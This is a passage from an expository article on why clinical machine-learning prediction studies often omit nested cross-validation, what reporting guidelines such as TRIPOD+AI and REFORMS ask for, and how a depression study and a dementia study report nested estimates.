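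The computation required does seem to affect how researchers nest. Rowe and colleagues point out that one of their two nested studies fixed some hyperparameters in advance to shorten training. *Development and evaluation of machine learning-based prediction-modelling for initial vancomycin serum concentrations* describes models that predict how much of an antibiotic will be in the blood of intensive-care patients with sepsis. To limit complexity, the researchers tuned only hyperparameters with a meaningful effect and well-established ranges. They devoted the computation to the outer loop, which had 15 folds repeated five times, because they thought a single split too unreliable for a small data set.

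Manual tuning is harder to check. Sauer and colleagues think it is common and often unreported, which would explain both the missing descriptions and the missing nested estimates. But readers can't tell a paper whose author tuned by hand without reporting it from one whose author did not tune. Among the 31 cancer models with a stated method, 19 used cross-validation, and none of the listed methods was manual trial and error. Weaver and colleagues included "ad hoc" as a category in their protocol, but that too depends on what authors report.

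The third drawback, that nesting does not test the final model, cannot explain why researchers prefer ordinary cross-validation, which doesn't test the final model either. Yet 27 of the 31 breast cancer studies used cross-validation. The drawback could explain a preference for a permanent holdout, which does test the model that doctors would use, but it matters only to authors who deliver a model. In the cancer review, only 28 of the 62 papers presented a model or explained how to use it.

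### Skill and awareness

A researcher may also not know that tuning biases the estimate, or how to program nested resampling. Sauer and colleagues think the danger of reporting a tuning score is less widely known than the danger of reporting the training error. They add that much of the guidance on tuning is written for people who compare algorithms and doesn't address what to do about a final model. They also describe a more basic mistake, in which some users tune by cross-validation, train the final model, and report its error on the training data, believing that this error is cross-validated. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg pointed out this mistake in 2019 and cited a paper that appears to have made it.

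No review measured what authors knew, but the other errors in the same papers suggest a general shortage of statistical training. Andaur Navarro and colleagues judged that 62 of the 152 studies they reviewed handled missing data badly and that 85 had too few patients with the outcome for the number of features. In the cancer review, 30 of the 62 papers analysed only patients with complete records, and three papers on survival times measured performance in a way that ignored patients who had left the study early. Four papers changed the proportion of patients with the outcome in the training data, and none then checked whether the predicted risks were still right.

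Authors who drop incomplete records and skip basic checks are unlikely to have considered an outer loop, so the missing nested estimates in many of these papers need no special explanation. This account fits the evidence better than the idea that they rejected nesting because it took too much computation.

Better software solves only part of the problem, because automating the preprocessing still takes programming skill that, according to Sauer and colleagues, not all users have. They consider it relatively rare for studies to report tuning any preprocessing other than feature selection, so some published nested estimates may not account for preprocessing choices that researchers made by hand.

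### Other tests and better-looking numbers

Instead of nesting, some researchers use a single untouched test set. This is legitimate when the set is large, but the ones in these reviews were small. In the cancer review, the median number of patients used for internal validation was between 122 and 162, depending on the type of model. With a true error of 25%, a test on so few patients has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The 25 papers that split their samples could have reduced this noise by rotating the test set. Split samples were still the most popular method, probably out of habit, since they are easy to explain and program.

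Testing a model on data from another hospital or a later period also makes the outer loop unnecessary, but few studies did this. External tests appeared in only 14 of the 62 cancer papers, 19 of the 152 studies in the broader review, one of the 31 on breast cancer, and none of the 12 on Alzheimer's disease. External testing can therefore explain only a small part of why nested estimates are missing.

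The remaining explanation is that the tuning score looks better. Suppose that 50 of the hospital's 200 patients came back within 30 days. A rule that uses no features and predicts that nobody will come back is wrong for 25% of patients. The tree's tuning score is slightly better, at 24% error, but its nested estimate is worse, at 28.5%. A researcher who reports the tuning score can publish the tree as an improvement on the rule, a claim the nested estimate would not support.

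In the cancer review, studies reported two c statistics for eight models, one measured on the model's own training data and one corrected for optimism. The corrected value was lower by a median of 0.05. Of the review's 152 models, 89 had a reported uncorrected c statistic and only 26 had a corrected one.

A fair estimate can also look poor beside those from other studies. *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife* (Massell, Preisig and colleagues, 2025) reported nested c statistics of 0.65 to 0.68. The two most comparable earlier studies reported 0.71 and 0.76, and neither appears to have used nested resampling. Massell and colleagues suggest that this may have made those estimates too high. They also mention that the studies differed in population, predictors and how they diagnosed depression, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the missing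 outer loop.

This shows that authors can benefit from leaving out the outer loop, but not that they leave it out for that reason, because an author unaware of the bias would report the same number as one who wants to hide it.

### What the guidelines ask for

Medical researchers have had two main tools for checking prediction studies. TRIPOD (2015) is a checklist of what authors should report, and PROBAST (2019) is a set of questions for judging a study's risk of bias. One PROBAST question is whether the authors accounted for overfitting and optimism in model performance. It doesn't mention tuning, so reviewers have to decide whether a cross-validated tuning score is enough to answer yes. When Weaver and colleagues planned their review, they added the term "data leakage" to this question to make it clearer for machine learning.

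In 2021, Andaur Navarro and colleagues recommended both tools to machine-learning researchers, along with cross-validation or the bootstrap for internal validation, but did not mention nesting. A researcher who followed this advice exactly could tune and evaluate on the same folds and believe the validation was complete.

Weaver and colleagues counted six other guidelines written for machine learning and found that none was widely used. Their own draft checklist includes the order of the modelling steps and the data used in each, the performance of every model compared, the approach to tuning, and the predictors in the final model. The order of the steps and their data are the most useful for judging an estimate, because they show whether the test patients' data had already been used for tuning. Weaver and colleagues also decided that sharing code does not count as reporting, since readers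 should be able to follow the method from the text.

TRIPOD+AI, the extension of TRIPOD to machine learning, followed in 2024. It includes items on all the steps of building the model, including any tuning, and on the method of internal validation. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for research in any science that uses machine learning, also includes items on the tuning and on how the authors divided the data. Both are lists of things to report, so authors can satisfy them without nesting, for example by describing a single untouched test set. The checklists can still make a biased procedure visible. A reader who learns that the authors tuned on all 200 patients and took the error from the same folds can tell that the reported error is biased downward.

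### A study that reports nested estimates

The depression study by Massell and colleagues is a good example of a study that reports nested estimates. The data come from 1,350 residents of Lausanne, Switzerland, aged 35 to 66, who had never had major depression when the study began. During a follow-up of up to about 14 years, 295 (22%) had a first episode. The researchers chose 29 candidate predictors before the analysis because earlier research had linked them to depression. They compared logistic regression, an elastic net, a random forest and XGBoost.

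The outer loop was ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, which gave 100 tests on about 135 people each. Within each outer training part, a random search scored every configuration by four-fold cross-validation repeated 25 times. A research group with an ordinary cohort was therefore able to run nested resampling even though it took 10,000 fits for each configuration tried. The program filled in missing values and rescaled the features again in each outer round.

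The paper reports results for all four algorithms, not only the best one. The c statistic was 0.68 for the elastic net, 0.67 for logistic regression and XGBoost, and 0.65 for the random forest. Logistic regression had no hyperparameters to tune, so it serves as a baseline for judging whether the search helped, and here the search gained almost nothing. The supplement lists the tuned hyperparameters, their ranges, and a summary of the values chosen in the 100 outer rounds. Plots show how much the results varied from round to round.

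Massell and colleagues also report several measures, which keeps any single one from misleading readers. All four algorithms had an accuracy of 78%, but predicting no depression for everybody would have been just as accurate, because 78% of the participants never became depressed. At the usual cut-off, the models found only 2% to 13% of the people who later had an episode.

The main text does not give the number of configurations that the random search tried, and it describes no final model trained on all 1,350 people. The estimates therefore describe four ways of building a model, and a clinic would have to train a model again before it could use any of them.

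Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues (2026), in *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection*, used a much larger data set of 155,997 visits by 47,400 patients to research centres in the United States. They kept each patient's visits together in one of five outer folds. They used only two inner folds, tried up to 1,000 random configurations per algorithm, and included feature selection in the search. They state which steps took place inside the training folds, so a reader can check for leakage.

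They then used the outer results to choose the best of six algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result is slightly optimistic. With 47,400 patients, the bias is small. If all six were equally good, the highest measured accuracy would be too high by at most about 0.3 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that patients from the same research centre could be in both the training and test folds. The authors want doctors in the British health service to use the model, but the nested estimate only shows how it performs on new patients at the American centres.

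These two papers suggest what a reader needs to see in a nested report:

- the number of independent cases, such as patients, and how many of them had the outcome;
- what one row of the data represents, and which rows the authors kept together in the same fold;
- every step that the authors carried out before dividing the data, including choices made by hand;
- the search, both loops and the configurations chosen in the outer rounds, along with the measure used to choose them;
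- the outer result of every algorithm compared, next to that of a simple rule or an untuned model;
- whether the authors changed anything after seeing an outer result, and how many versions they tried;
- whether a final model exists, how the authors trained it, and whether anyone has tested it on new cases.

The hospital could fit nearly all of this into a paragraph:

The data cover 200 patients from one hospital, one row each, of whom 50 came back within 30 days. A program compared 60 configurations of a decision tree (minimum leaf sizes from 5 to 24 patients and three ways of filling in missing values) by their error rate in five-fold cross-validation. It repeated this search in each of five outer rounds, each time using 160 patients. The five resulting trees made 57 errors on the 200 held-out patients, or 28.5%. Predicting that nobody comes back would give 50 errors, or 25%. The minimum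 leaf sizes selected in the five rounds were 12, 14, 12, 19 and 9. The analysts ran the outer loop once and changed nothing afterwards. The final tree, tuned and trained on all 200 patients, has at least 12 patients in each leaf and fills in missing values with the median. Nobody has tested it on new patients.
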